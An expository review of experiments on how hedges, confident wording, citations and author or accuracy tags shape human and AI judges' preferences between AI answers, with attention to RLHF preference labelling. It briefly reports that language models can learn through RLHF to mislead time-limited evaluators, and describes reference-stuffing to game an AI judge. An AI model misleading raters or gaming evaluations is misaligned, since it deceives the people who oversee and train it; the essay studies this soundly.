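The gain in accuracy depended on the system being so unreliable. Participants who had no AI answers were right 74.2% of the time, so the hedges mostly undid harm the system had caused. If the system had been right 90% of the time, the same random hedges would probably have lowered accuracy.

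Kim and colleagues also asked people whether they would want to use the system, which was the closest of their questions to a measure of preference. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.25 without hedges, 3.36 with impersonal hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. First-person hedges significantly improved the answers people gave but also made people less willing to use the system, so a developer who trained on what users liked would be inclined to remove them.

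Hedges are more useful when they appear on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), experimenters hedged exactly the answers they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers barely changed. In another condition, the system's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged, and only 69% of the hedged answers were wrong. Acceptance of right answers fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. The changes in this condition were not statistically significant, but they illustrate how hedging a right answer can make people less likely to accept it.

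Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared hedged, plain and emphatic wording in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they published the plan before collecting data. The 304 participants used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated it again on the same slider. The hedged responses used phrases like "I'm not sure", and the emphatic ones used words like "undoubtedly".

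Wu and colleagues found that plain responses moved people the most towards the AI's position, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. They had predicted that more confident wording would change beliefs more. People were also significantly more likely to switch sides after plain responses than after hedged ones, but the difference between emphatic and hedged responses was not significant.

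The published tests compare the plain and emphatic versions only with the hedged one. A rough calculation puts the gap between plain and emphatic wording at about two standard errors, so the evidence that emphasis backfires is borderline. Still, the order matches Zhou and colleagues' data, with plain wording first, explicit certainty second and hedges last. The two measures are very different, so their agreement is some reason to take the pattern seriously.

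An answer may need to sound sure when it corrects a false statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response to them. Some responses rejected the statement outright, with wording such as "is false". Others rejected it indirectly, for example by calling it an oversimplification, and some of these affirmed the statement first. The rest only affirmed it.

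Among English and German speakers, only outright rejection of the false statement reliably lowered its accuracy ratings. After an indirect correction, 29% of their ratings described the statement as inaccurate. Outright rejection raised this to 44% among German speakers and 47% among English speakers. The responses averaged almost 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any correction, so many people may have missed it.

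Unlike the other participants, Chinese speakers were reliably corrected only by responses that first affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. This difference could be due to chance or to who took part, since each combination of language and response type had only about 25 people if the 300 were evenly divided, and the Chinese speakers reported more education than the others. The experiment also measured whether people learned that they were wrong, not which response they preferred. The same people might well have picked the gentler one if asked for their preference.

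### Citations as claims of accuracy

A citation in an answer is also an in-text claim of accuracy, because it implies that a source supports the statement. Unlike "I am certain", a citation gives readers something to check, but many don't check it. In Kim and colleagues' raw data, participants clicked on a link in only 31% to 35% of cases. One participant reported trusting an answer whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

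*Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from a public site where people compare AI systems that search the web. Its model of people's choices included the number of citations, which had a coefficient of 0.209. A one-unit difference on the scale used would turn an even split into about 55 to 45 in favour of the answer with more citations. Citing Wikipedia had a small negative coefficient of −0.071.

According to *SciArena* (2025), Search Arena users favoured answers with more citations whether or not the sources backed the claims. On SciArena, a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, the number of citations mattered less, and users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. They also favoured long answers less strongly (the coefficient for length was 0.141, against 0.33 on Search Arena). People who ask about scientific literature may be better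 at judging sources, or more willing to open them.

A later analysis of the SciArena votes is evidence against a general preference for answers with more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a response's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points when its advantage in citation diversity grew by one standard deviation, but fell by 3.5 points when its advantage in total citations grew by one standard deviation. One possible explanation is that, at a given level of diversity, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources.

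These are all correlations in votes, and an answer with many sources may also be better researched. A fairer test would add irrelevant or invented references to a finished answer. The best-known results of this kind concern language models that act as judges. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Chen and colleagues (2024) found that such judges treated references as a sign of quality even when they were irrelevant. The same paper describes a failed attempt to exploit this weakness by stuffing answers with references. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often marked the answer down because the citations were unnecessary. Both results come from an earlier generation of models, and neither can replace a test on human raters.

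### Why confidence persuades

Psychologists call the usual explanation the confidence heuristic. When people can't check what somebody knows, they use confidence as a sign of knowledge. This is often sensible, since people who know a subject tend to be surer about it than people who are guessing.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed that the rule can favour the worse adviser. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks this adviser gave a 70% chance of rising did rise. The other made more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In two of them, the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

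Like raters, the students compared two sources and favoured one. But the advisers were supposed to be human, and the students judged them on a series of numerical forecasts instead of the wording of a single answer.

A confident tone can be a less reliable guide with AI than with people. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that the assertiveness of GPT-4o's explanations was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty, a measure of the probability it assigned to its own answer. Newer models may do better or worse, so each system has to be tested to see whether it makes sense to trust its confident tone.

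Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that people who think more reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappears when the situation is highly certain. If raters of AI answers react similarly, this might help explain why they sometimes rate emphatic wording lower than plain wording.

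Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that people are also less swayed by a speaker's confidence once the speaker turns out to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues observed something similar with AI answers. They had three new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a trivia game, with feedback after each round. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look it up.

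When the system used confident wording only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They made the correct decision in only 86% of the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable by then. A third group saw five hedged right answers early on and recovered to 98%. Confident mistakes therefore harmed people's later decisions, while needless hedging did not. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who were trying but were misled.

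Players lost trust slowly, even with feedback. In the early rounds, those in the second group relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers. Preference raters usually aren't told whether the answer they chose was right, so a system can give them many confident wrong answers without losing their trust.

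## Does a tag beside an answer change how people judge it?

Tags change people's judgments in several tasks that resemble preference labelling, sometimes by a lot. But it is unclear whether a tag such as "high confidence" or "verified accurate" changes which of two AI answers a rater chooses. A literature search found no published experiment that randomly assigned such tags to answers in a preference task, although one may exist.

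*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) says that simple changes in wording or display shift raters' preferences. In the work it cites for this, raters were shown calculated scores, trained to judge in a particular way or asked a reworded question. Neither option was described as confident or accurate, so this work doesn't show how such tags affect judgments.

The remaining evidence is indirect. In some experiments, people compare two options, but the description is about the system, an advertisement or the author rather than confidence. In others, the description is about confidence, but people decide whether to accept a piece of advice rather than compare options.

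### Beliefs about the system

The closest experiment on beliefs in a preference task is about self-driving cars. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of driving-simulator videos and told them their preferences would help improve the car. Before the comparisons, one randomly chosen group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake a slower vehicle. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a third watched no video.

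Each participant then compared 15 pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one of them the car saved time in a way that could be dangerous if it made a mistake. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one video and stayed behind in the other. The overtaking succeeded, so someone who judged only what happened in the video had no reason to rate it lower.

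People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes will favour caution more about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so the experiment doesn't show whether the crashes made people more cautious, the safe drive made them less so, or both.

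The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of those to get three groups of 46. They also analysed only responses in which participants said they were extremely confident, because low confidence on paid research sites often means someone is rushing. But participants reported their confidence after watching the first video, which may have affected how sure they felt. If it did, the filtering may have left groups that were no longer comparable, even though the original assignment was random.

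Dandekar and colleagues explain the result with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α(v(A) − v(B)))

Here v(A) is how well the rater expects behaviour A to turn out, given what the rater believes the system can do, and α sets how closely choices follow these expectations. Suppose two raters watch the same videos and agree that overtaking is worth 1 point if it works and −10 if the car crashes, while staying behind is worth 0. One thinks the car has a 5% chance of crashing if it overtakes, so for that rater overtaking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The other thinks the chance is 20%, which gives 0.80 − 2.00 = −1.20. With α = 1, the first rater has a 61% chance of choosing the overtaking video and the second has a 23% chance.

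This way of choosing makes sense if the belief is accurate. Dandekar and colleagues trained a simulated agent to cross a small grid with cliffs, using preferences from artificial raters with different beliefs about how often the agent would act at random. Training usually went best when the belief matched the agent's true error rate. The exception was an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, which did better when raters assumed it made no errors.

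So a statement such as "this model is right 90% of the time" can lead raters to prefer one of two answers even when the same model wrote both, because a mistake may do more harm in one than in the other. For example, if one answer names an exact dose of a medicine and the other suggests asking a pharmacist, a rater who has just learned that the system is often wrong could reasonably switch to the second. But a crash video is much stronger evidence about a system than a two-word tag, so a tag may not have as large an effect.

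A similar effect appears with chatbot answers. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, inserted a short advertisement at different positions in answers from 258 conversations and asked people which position they preferred. The two versions in each comparison had the same answer and advertisement, apart from small changes to make the advertisement read smoothly in its position. The researchers collected judgments on every pair twice, once with the advertisement marked "Sponsored" in both versions and once with no marker in either.

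Without the marker, people preferred the advertisement placed late in the answer to the same advertisement placed after the answer ended. Based on the fitted scores, the late placement would win about 56% of comparisons between the two, excluding ties. When both versions carried the marker, that share fell to 41%. The marker was part of the response and concerned payment, so the result is only weak evidence of how people react to claims of accuracy. But it shows that a description can change a preference between AI answers even when it doesn't openly favour either one.

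### Tags that name the author

The best evidence on how people judge two texts with different tags comes from an experiment with literary passages. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 passages from the English translation and had GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023, write its own version of each. 556 people each saw five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

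| Author tags | People choosing the AI passage | AI models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the tags increased how often people chose the AI passage by 13.7 percentage points. The log-odds of choosing it rose from −0.09 with correct tags to 0.47 with swapped ones. Half of that gap, 0.28, is the estimated strength of the tag. Applied to the two tagged groups, the formula from the earlier tag-swap example predicts that people without tags would choose the AI passage 54.7% of the time, close to the actual 55.3%.

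The effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The published intervals match a calculation that treats all 2,780 human choices as independent, but each person made five, so the intervals are slightly too narrow. If a person's choices have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 95% interval for the effect is about 8 to 19 points.

It is unclear whether people were reacting to the human author, the famous name, or both, because one tag read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plainer tags "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found the same pattern, but they used only AI models as judges in that version.

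The name is also relevant evidence because Queneau devised the exercises, so a passage by him probably carries out the exercise as he intended. A participant who believed the tag could reasonably lean towards that passage, and nobody in the third group knew that the tags were false.

The AI models' judgments shifted by 34.3 points, about two and a half times as much as people's. In another study of AI judges, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false tags raised Gemini's preference for texts attributed to Claude from 11% to 51%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI judges most favour texts tagged as the work of an expert, followed by those tagged as human, AI and unknown. These results matter to developers who use AI judges in place of human raters, but they don't show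 how people behave.

In another experiment, it was people who followed the tag. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logical accuracy of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Each person read 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy. For example, one argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw a single tag throughout, such as "written by human", or no tag.

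Comments with fallacies scored an average of 2.40 without a tag, 2.53 when the tag named an AI as the author, and 3.35 when it named a human. The average was 3.37 when the tag described a human with AI assistance, but 2.59 when it described an AI with human assistance. Sound comments averaged 3.84, and their ratings hardly varied with the tag.

The AI tag didn't lower ratings compared with no tag, but the human tag raised the ratings of bad arguments by almost a full point. Without the untagged group, the difference between the two tags could have looked like prejudice against AI. The human tag also made people worse at telling bad arguments from good ones, shrinking the gap between their ratings from about 1.4 points to 0.5. If a "verified accurate" tag worked the same way, it would inflate ratings most for answers that contain mistakes.

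Oddly, the human tag raised ratings only for the bad arguments. If people simply gave more credit to human authors, ratings of the sound comments should have risen too, since their average was well below the top of the five-point scale. People may have checked less carefully when they saw the human tag, which would make them more likely to miss a fallacy but have little effect on how they rated a sound comment. Participants who saw either of the human-led tags finished in around 25 minutes, about three minutes sooner than the rest.

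Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two tags after correction for multiple comparisons. This is very different from the 34-point shift on literary passages, perhaps because the models were mostly newer or because the task was different. A fallacy is a definite flaw that a judge can find in the text, while how well a passage matches a style is partly a matter of taste. Tags may also have more influence when a judge sees two opposing ones side by side. Nobody has varied these features separately, so it is too early to say whether AI judges are more or less susceptible than people.

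### Confidence shown beside advice

Experiments on advice use wording that is closer to a confidence tag, but their task is less like a preference task because people usually see one recommendation and decide whether to follow it or keep their own answer.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering a puzzle, participants saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the recommendations and made half of them correct.

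On eight puzzles, the system stated high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and participants' final answers were 20 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. On seven others, it stated high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. On the remaining five, it stated moderate confidence.

Participants took the statements seriously. They were more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong recommendation when the system was highly confident, and they often rejected right recommendations that came with low confidence. They had no way of knowing in advance that, over the whole session, the statements would be almost useless as a guide. Of the 15 that expressed high or low confidence, eight correctly indicated whether the recommendation was right and seven were misleading.

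Some of the gap between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles rather than the statement, because every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same recommendations and levels of confidence. The gap also depends on how many recommendations were right in each set, since wrong advice, unlike right advice, usually can't correct a mistake.

One result suggests that the puzzles did matter. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of how readily people gave up right answers for wrong advice. It was 0.46 when the system's confidence was high, 0.07 when it was moderate, and 0.14 when it was slight. If the puzzles made no difference, the value for moderate confidence should fall between the other two. Assigning the confidence level at random for each participant would have separated its effect from that of the puzzle.

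Participants also rated how useful each recommendation was on a four-point scale, the closest this experiment came to measuring preference. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48, moderately confident advice 2.24 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Whether the confidence fitted the recommendation made much less difference, with averages of 2.21 and 2.09. The same doubt about the puzzles applies, but training a system on such ratings would mostly reward it for expressing confidence.

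A more confident AI judgment is not always more persuasive. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had people read personal accounts, such as a description of a car accident, and judge whether the writer was lying. Each account came with a prediction from a fictitious AI system and one of five confidence levels, from "indecisive" to "very confident". The system was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others. The analysis covered 373 people, who judged ten accounts each.

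People followed the more accurate system more closely. But the more confident a prediction was, the further their judgments were from it, especially when the system judged that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the more accurate system. They suggest this happened because participants overestimated their own ability to spot lies, people assume honesty by default, and calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. Agreeing with a very confident accusation means going further against these tendencies than agreeing with a hesitant one.

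This is the clearest sign that a confidence tag can backfire, but the scale might explain part of the pattern. Predictions ran from −50 (certain lie) to 50 (certain truth), and participants answered with a slider. If departure means the distance between the slider and the prediction, a participant who ignored the system and always answered 0 would be 5 points away from a hesitant prediction of 5 and 45 points away from a confident one of 45. A participant who tended to believe people and always answered 15 would be 30 points away from a confident prediction of truth at 45 and 60 points away from a confident prediction of a lie at −45. Neither participant would be reacting to the system's confidence. A group that judged the same accounts without predictions would help separate these explanations.

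The title is also slightly unfair to the participants. The experimenters assigned confidence levels to the accounts at random, so predictions stated with high confidence were no more likely to be right than those stated with low confidence, and ignoring the confidence did not make people less accurate. The mistake people made in the group with the 89% accurate system was to overrule it when it was much more accurate than they were.

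It is unclear which of these results would apply to preference raters. Someone who has already solved a puzzle or judged a witness has an answer to defend, but a rater seeing two responses for the first time may not, and so could be easier to sway. Raters also don't have to accuse anyone, so the reluctance to accuse people in the lie-detection task would seldom arise.

### A rating can change when a belief does not

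People often give a text lower ratings when they think an AI wrote it. Haverals and Martin review experiments in which readers rated identical articles as less competent and trustworthy when the tag named a machine, and found AI arguments less convincing once they knew the source. These ratings don't show that the tag makes a text less persuasive, because an argument may change a reader's opinion even if the reader rates it as unconvincing. Nahar and colleagues note a similar contrast in earlier research, where people often rate writing and news lower when AI is involved, yet may rely on AI systems, or even prefer them, when making decisions.

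Readers' ratings of a text can differ from their beliefs about its subject, because a rating may include their opinion of whoever produced the text, and they may have other grounds for what they believe.

Suppose a reader thinks Canberra and Sydney are equally likely to be the capital of Australia, and then sees the one-word answer "Canberra". If the reader believes the source is right 90% of the time, they should become 90% confident that the answer is correct. If a tag lowers their trust in the source to 60%, they should become only 60% confident.

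Suppose the answer adds that parliament sits in Canberra, which the reader remembers is true, and say this fact alone makes Canberra 19 times as likely as Sydney. Combined with the source's claim, it raises the probability of Canberra to 99.4% if the reader trusts the source and 96.6% if the reader doubts it. The tag now changes the reader's belief by less than 3 percentage points, because the reader can judge the reason without trusting the author. The same reader might still give the tagged answer a much lower score for trustworthiness.

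A confidence or accuracy tag could change which answer people prefer even if it doesn't change their beliefs about, say, the capital of Australia. An experiment that found no effect of tags on belief would therefore not show that preference labels are unaffected.

Some evidence also suggests that raters do not hold their preferences very firmly. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better AI response in each of 20 pairs. After four of those choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why. In 91% of these cases the explanation did not mention the switch, and 39 of the 50 people never mentioned it. One participant had picked a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and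 accurate".

The heading worked rather like a false tag, but participants had already made their choices, so it could not have altered the preference labels. Some people may also have noticed the switch and said nothing, and nine who had never mentioned it during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Still, the experiment suggests that many raters can readily find reasons to favour whichever response is presented as the better one.

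## Does reading the full response reduce the effect?

Reading a whole response should weaken a tag's effect if the rater can judge the content, but may change little otherwise. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read more or less of tagged AI answers, so the main support for this view comes from research on food. Studies of preference raters do show how much of a response they look at and how easily they miss a false statement about it.

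### Tasting the beef

*How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988) tested the same question with the lean beef example. The advantage of the "75% lean" wording over "25% fat" shrank when consumers tasted the meat.

Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which a person's judgment is a weighted average of everything they know about the product:

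J = (w_d·d + w_p·p + w_c·c) / (w_d + w_p + w_c)

Here d is how favourable the description is, p is the person's prior opinion, and c is the impression they get from the product itself. Each w is the weight of the corresponding piece of information.

As an invented example, suppose "75% lean" counts as +1 and "25% fat" as −1, the prior opinion is a neutral 0, and the description and the prior each have a weight of 1. Before tasting, c has no weight, so the two judgments are 1/2 and −1/2, a gap of 1.0. Now suppose everyone tastes the beef, finds it fairly good (c = 0.6), and gives the taste a weight of 3. The judgments become (1 + 1.8)/5 = 0.56 and (−1 + 1.8)/5 = 0.16, and the gap falls to 0.4. The gap would be 0.4 for any value of c, because both groups taste the same meat.

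If people added their impressions instead of averaging them, a pleasant taste would raise both judgments equally and the gap would stay the same. The gap was smaller after tasting, which is evidence against simple addition.

Averaging can also be right. If each source of information has its own random, normally distributed error, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to sources whose errors have less variance. Weights of 3 for taste and 1 for the description would be correct if the errors in taste had a third of the variance of those in the description. But if someone assigned the description by tossing a coin, its correct weight is zero, and tasting reduces the error that comes from giving it any weight but doesn't remove it.

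### Reading without being able to judge

Levin and Gaeth's explanation applies to "diagnostic" experiences, which help a person tell good from bad. Tasting beef is diagnostic because most people know whether they like what they are eating. A rater who reads the answer "Sydney" can't tell from it whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

In the model, a rater who learns little from the text gives it a low weight. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 3, the gap falls only from 1.0 to 0.8, and with a weight of zero it stays at 1.0 even if the rater reads every word. The same rater may still be able to tell whether a response is clear. Full reading might therefore weaken a tag's effect on judgments of clarity but barely change its effect on judgments of accuracy, and a single question about which response is "better" would combine the two effects.

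Judging a medical treatment is more like rating an AI answer than judging beef is. Levin, Schnittjer and Thee (1988), in *Information framing effects in social and personal decisions*, told some people that a new treatment had a "50% success rate" and others that it had a "50% failure rate". The first group rated the treatment as more effective and were more willing to recommend it, even to their immediate family. The researchers described the effect as robust when people need outside information to make a judgment. A rater who has to look up a fact to check an answer is in a similar position.

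The effect may persist even when people can judge the product for themselves. In *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997) had people taste chocolate with realistic packaging that described it as either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The wording affected only women, for whom fat content was particularly important. This suggests people who care most about an attribute may also react most to a description of it. If that holds for AI answers, raters who care about accuracy could be especially sensitive to a "verified accurate" tag.

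The averaging model also assumes that the description doesn't change the experience. Suppose the favourable description makes the meat taste 0.2 points better and the unfavourable one makes it taste 0.2 points worse. With the same weights as before, the gap after tasting is 0.64 instead of 0.4. A tag could affect reading similarly, by making a rater more forgiving of a vague sentence or less inclined to check a number. As described earlier, Nahar and colleagues' participants were worse at spotting fallacies when they believed a human had written the comment.

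Raters can also read a full response without checking it. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters reported far fewer errors in assertive responses than the researchers did. The raters may have read every sentence and believed it.

Reading may also show a rater that one response is much better than the other. The same tag then changes fewer choices, as in the earlier tag-swap example, even though its strength γ hasn't changed. An experimenter who compares only percentage points could wrongly conclude that the tag is weaker. Reading doesn't reduce the tag's effect in this way when the two responses are equally good.

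### How much do raters read?

The most detailed evidence comes from de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They recruited 300 native English speakers on Prolific, and each participant judged ten pairs of responses, so that three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The pairs came from the "helpful" part of a public Anthropic dataset. On average, the prompt was 84 words long and the two responses together totaled 272 words. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items.

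All the text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over it to make it readable. The software recorded which word the mouse was on and for how long. Earlier research found that this method gives results similar to eye tracking, which needs special equipment and usually a visit to a laboratory.

De Langis and colleagues counted a word as covered if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, participants covered 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Even a careful reader would score well below 100%, because people barely pause on words such as "a" and "the", or on predictable ones such as the speaker's name at the start of each turn. A rater may also have a good reason to stop early, for example when a response is plainly useless.

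The unread part may have been much smaller. De Langis and colleagues also report that participants skipped an average of about 16 words in the response they chose and 22 in the one they rejected. These counts must use a different definition from the coverage figure, because 55% coverage of an average chosen response would leave about 64 words uncovered. Perhaps a "skipped" word is one that the mouse never touched, in which case participants completely passed over about 11% of the chosen response and 17% of the rejected one.

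Where participants skipped words may matter more than how many they skipped. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. De Langis and colleagues think that people often make up their minds partway through. If so, a caveat in the last sentence is less likely to influence the choice than a confident claim in the first. A two-word tag beside the response might have an even greater advantage, since a rater can read it before starting the response.

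Participants re-read something in 54% of trials. The researchers counted this only if a participant had moved to another part of the page, then returned for at least a second. People re-read the response they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. The check could be fairly one-sided, because someone who re-reads only their favourite won't discover that the other response was better than it first seemed.

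Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often (p = 0.001), but the relationship is weak, so this is limited evidence that care produces better preference labels. If the test used all of the roughly 3,000 possible comparisons between two raters of the same pair, the reported statistic corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. Raters who disagreed read more slowly and switched between the two responses more often. There was no detectable difference in the amount of text covered, which was 58% for raters who agreed and 57% for those who didn't.

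Nobody assigned participants to re-read, so the cause of these patterns is unclear. Harder pairs may make people both hesitate and disagree. Careful raters may also re-read more and differ from the rest in other ways.

Agreement between raters would be a particularly poor measure of quality in an experiment with tags. If three raters all followed a "high confidence" tag on "Sydney", they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. De Langis and colleagues' experiment had no tags, so it can't show whether people who read more are less affected by tags.

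The interface probably changed people's behaviour too. Uncovering text with a mouse takes effort, so participants may have skipped more than usual. But they were told to read both responses carefully, and some people in a pilot study said the small window of readable text helped them focus. Others complained that it slowed them down. Raters using an ordinary page might read more or less than these participants did.

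### A false heading above a short text

In Wu's experiment, people saw the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. The result shows that people can accept a false description even when the text that contradicts it is on the screen. The responses were only 50 to 500 characters long, or at most about 90 words, so length doesn't explain the result.

Wu also classified people's written explanations, and the results are mixed on whether people trusted the heading over the text in the 91% of cases where they didn't mention the switch.

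| What the explanation contained | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the response shown on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Only general remarks, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 explanations in the third row show that participants took in the substituted text and defended it as their own choice. The 69 in the second row describe the response the participant had actually picked. Wu sees these as a sign of implicit memory, but some participants may have written from memory without looking at the page again, because they had read both responses moments earlier and had no reason to expect a substitution. The general remarks fit either account, or participants may not have read anything very closely.

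The coding also counted participants as having missed the swap if they criticised the displayed response without saying that it was the wrong one. AI models did the initial coding, and people checked the classifications of what each explanation described. The 9% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how often participants objected, but a less certain one of how often they noticed.

Many participants may have had only a weak preference between the responses. Their choices matched the dataset's existing preference labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. De Langis and colleagues' participants matched the labels slightly more often on similar material, at 59%. A person with a weak preference has little reason to object when the other response appears, and may find it easy to praise it.

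The experiment suggests that having the full text in view does little to protect people from a tag's influence if they don't check the tag against the text. But the heading appeared only after the choice, and it described what participants had just done, which they would expect the website to know. Readers might be more suspicious of a claim that an answer is accurate, particularly if it came from the company that made the system.

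False headings could still affect later choices. Wu cites earlier research in which secretly swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices. His own experiment didn't ask participants to judge the same pair again, so it is unknown whether this would happen with AI answers.

Asking raters whether a tag influenced them would not settle the question either, because they may not know. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and they pointed instead to differences that didn't exist.

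### Time and pay

Most paid raters earn a fixed amount per task, so they earn more per hour if they skip some of the reading. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of responses. Participants spent around 320 milliseconds per word on the responses. If that average covers every word, a typical pair took nearly a minute and a half and ten pairs took over 14 minutes, which works out at about $12 an hour before counting the prompts and the tutorial. Someone who glanced at a tag and chose within 20 seconds would earn $54 an hour on the same basis. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 95% to take part, so the risk of having work rejected gave them a reason not to rush, but a quick choice of the tagged response is hard to distinguish from an honest preference.

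Paying raters for accuracy could reduce the effect, but how much would depend on what they can learn by reading. Suppose a rater earns a bonus of 50 cents for picking the right answer. A doctor who skims has a 60% chance of being right about a medical question, and reading carefully raises this to 90%, which adds 15 cents to the expected bonus. For a rater with no medical knowledge, reading might raise the chance from 60% to 62%, which adds one cent. If this rater knows that the tagged answer is right 73% of the time, as in the earlier example of an informative tag, following the tag adds 6.5 cents and takes no time. The bonus would encourage the doctor to read and the other rater to follow the tag.

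Unpaid raters don't necessarily read carefully either. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a French government website where volunteers ask their own questions and compare two AI answers. They had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users have no financial reason to rush, and they know what they wanted to find out. But many come to learn, and almost a third of the topics are in science, technology and education, so they may often not know enough to check the answers. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so at least the names can't influence the choice.

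More effort could also weaken a tag by making people think about its source. Shiv, Edell and Payne (1997), in *Factors Affecting the Impact of Negatively and Positively Framed Ad Messages*, distinguished thoughts about an advertisement's claims from thoughts about the advertiser's tactics. When people did little processing of the advertisement before choosing a brand, thoughts about its claims had more influence on their choices. A rater with more time might likewise ask who decided that an answer was "verified", and why. In the averaging model, this lowers the weight of the description. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gap from 1.0 to 0.67, even if the rater learns nothing from the text.

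A favourable description isn't always more persuasive to people who think less. In the advertising results, when processing was limited, people chose the sponsoring brand more often if its claims were framed negatively.

Training may make the text itself more persuasive. Wu cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which evaluators worked under time limits, as evidence that language models can learn through RLHF to mislead people. If a wrong answer looks right, reading more of it could strengthen the effect of a false "verified accurate" tag, because the text would seem to confirm the tag.

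### The missing experiment

To find out whether reading reduces the effect, an experimenter would have to vary the tag, the amount of reading and the rater's expertise in the same study. Nurses and electricians could each judge answers about medicine and about wiring. Each group would be expert on half of the questions, which would separate knowledge of the subject from other differences between the groups. Every pair would contain one right and one wrong answer of similar length, and the experimenter would place the "verified accurate" tag beside one of them at random. Some raters would see no tags.

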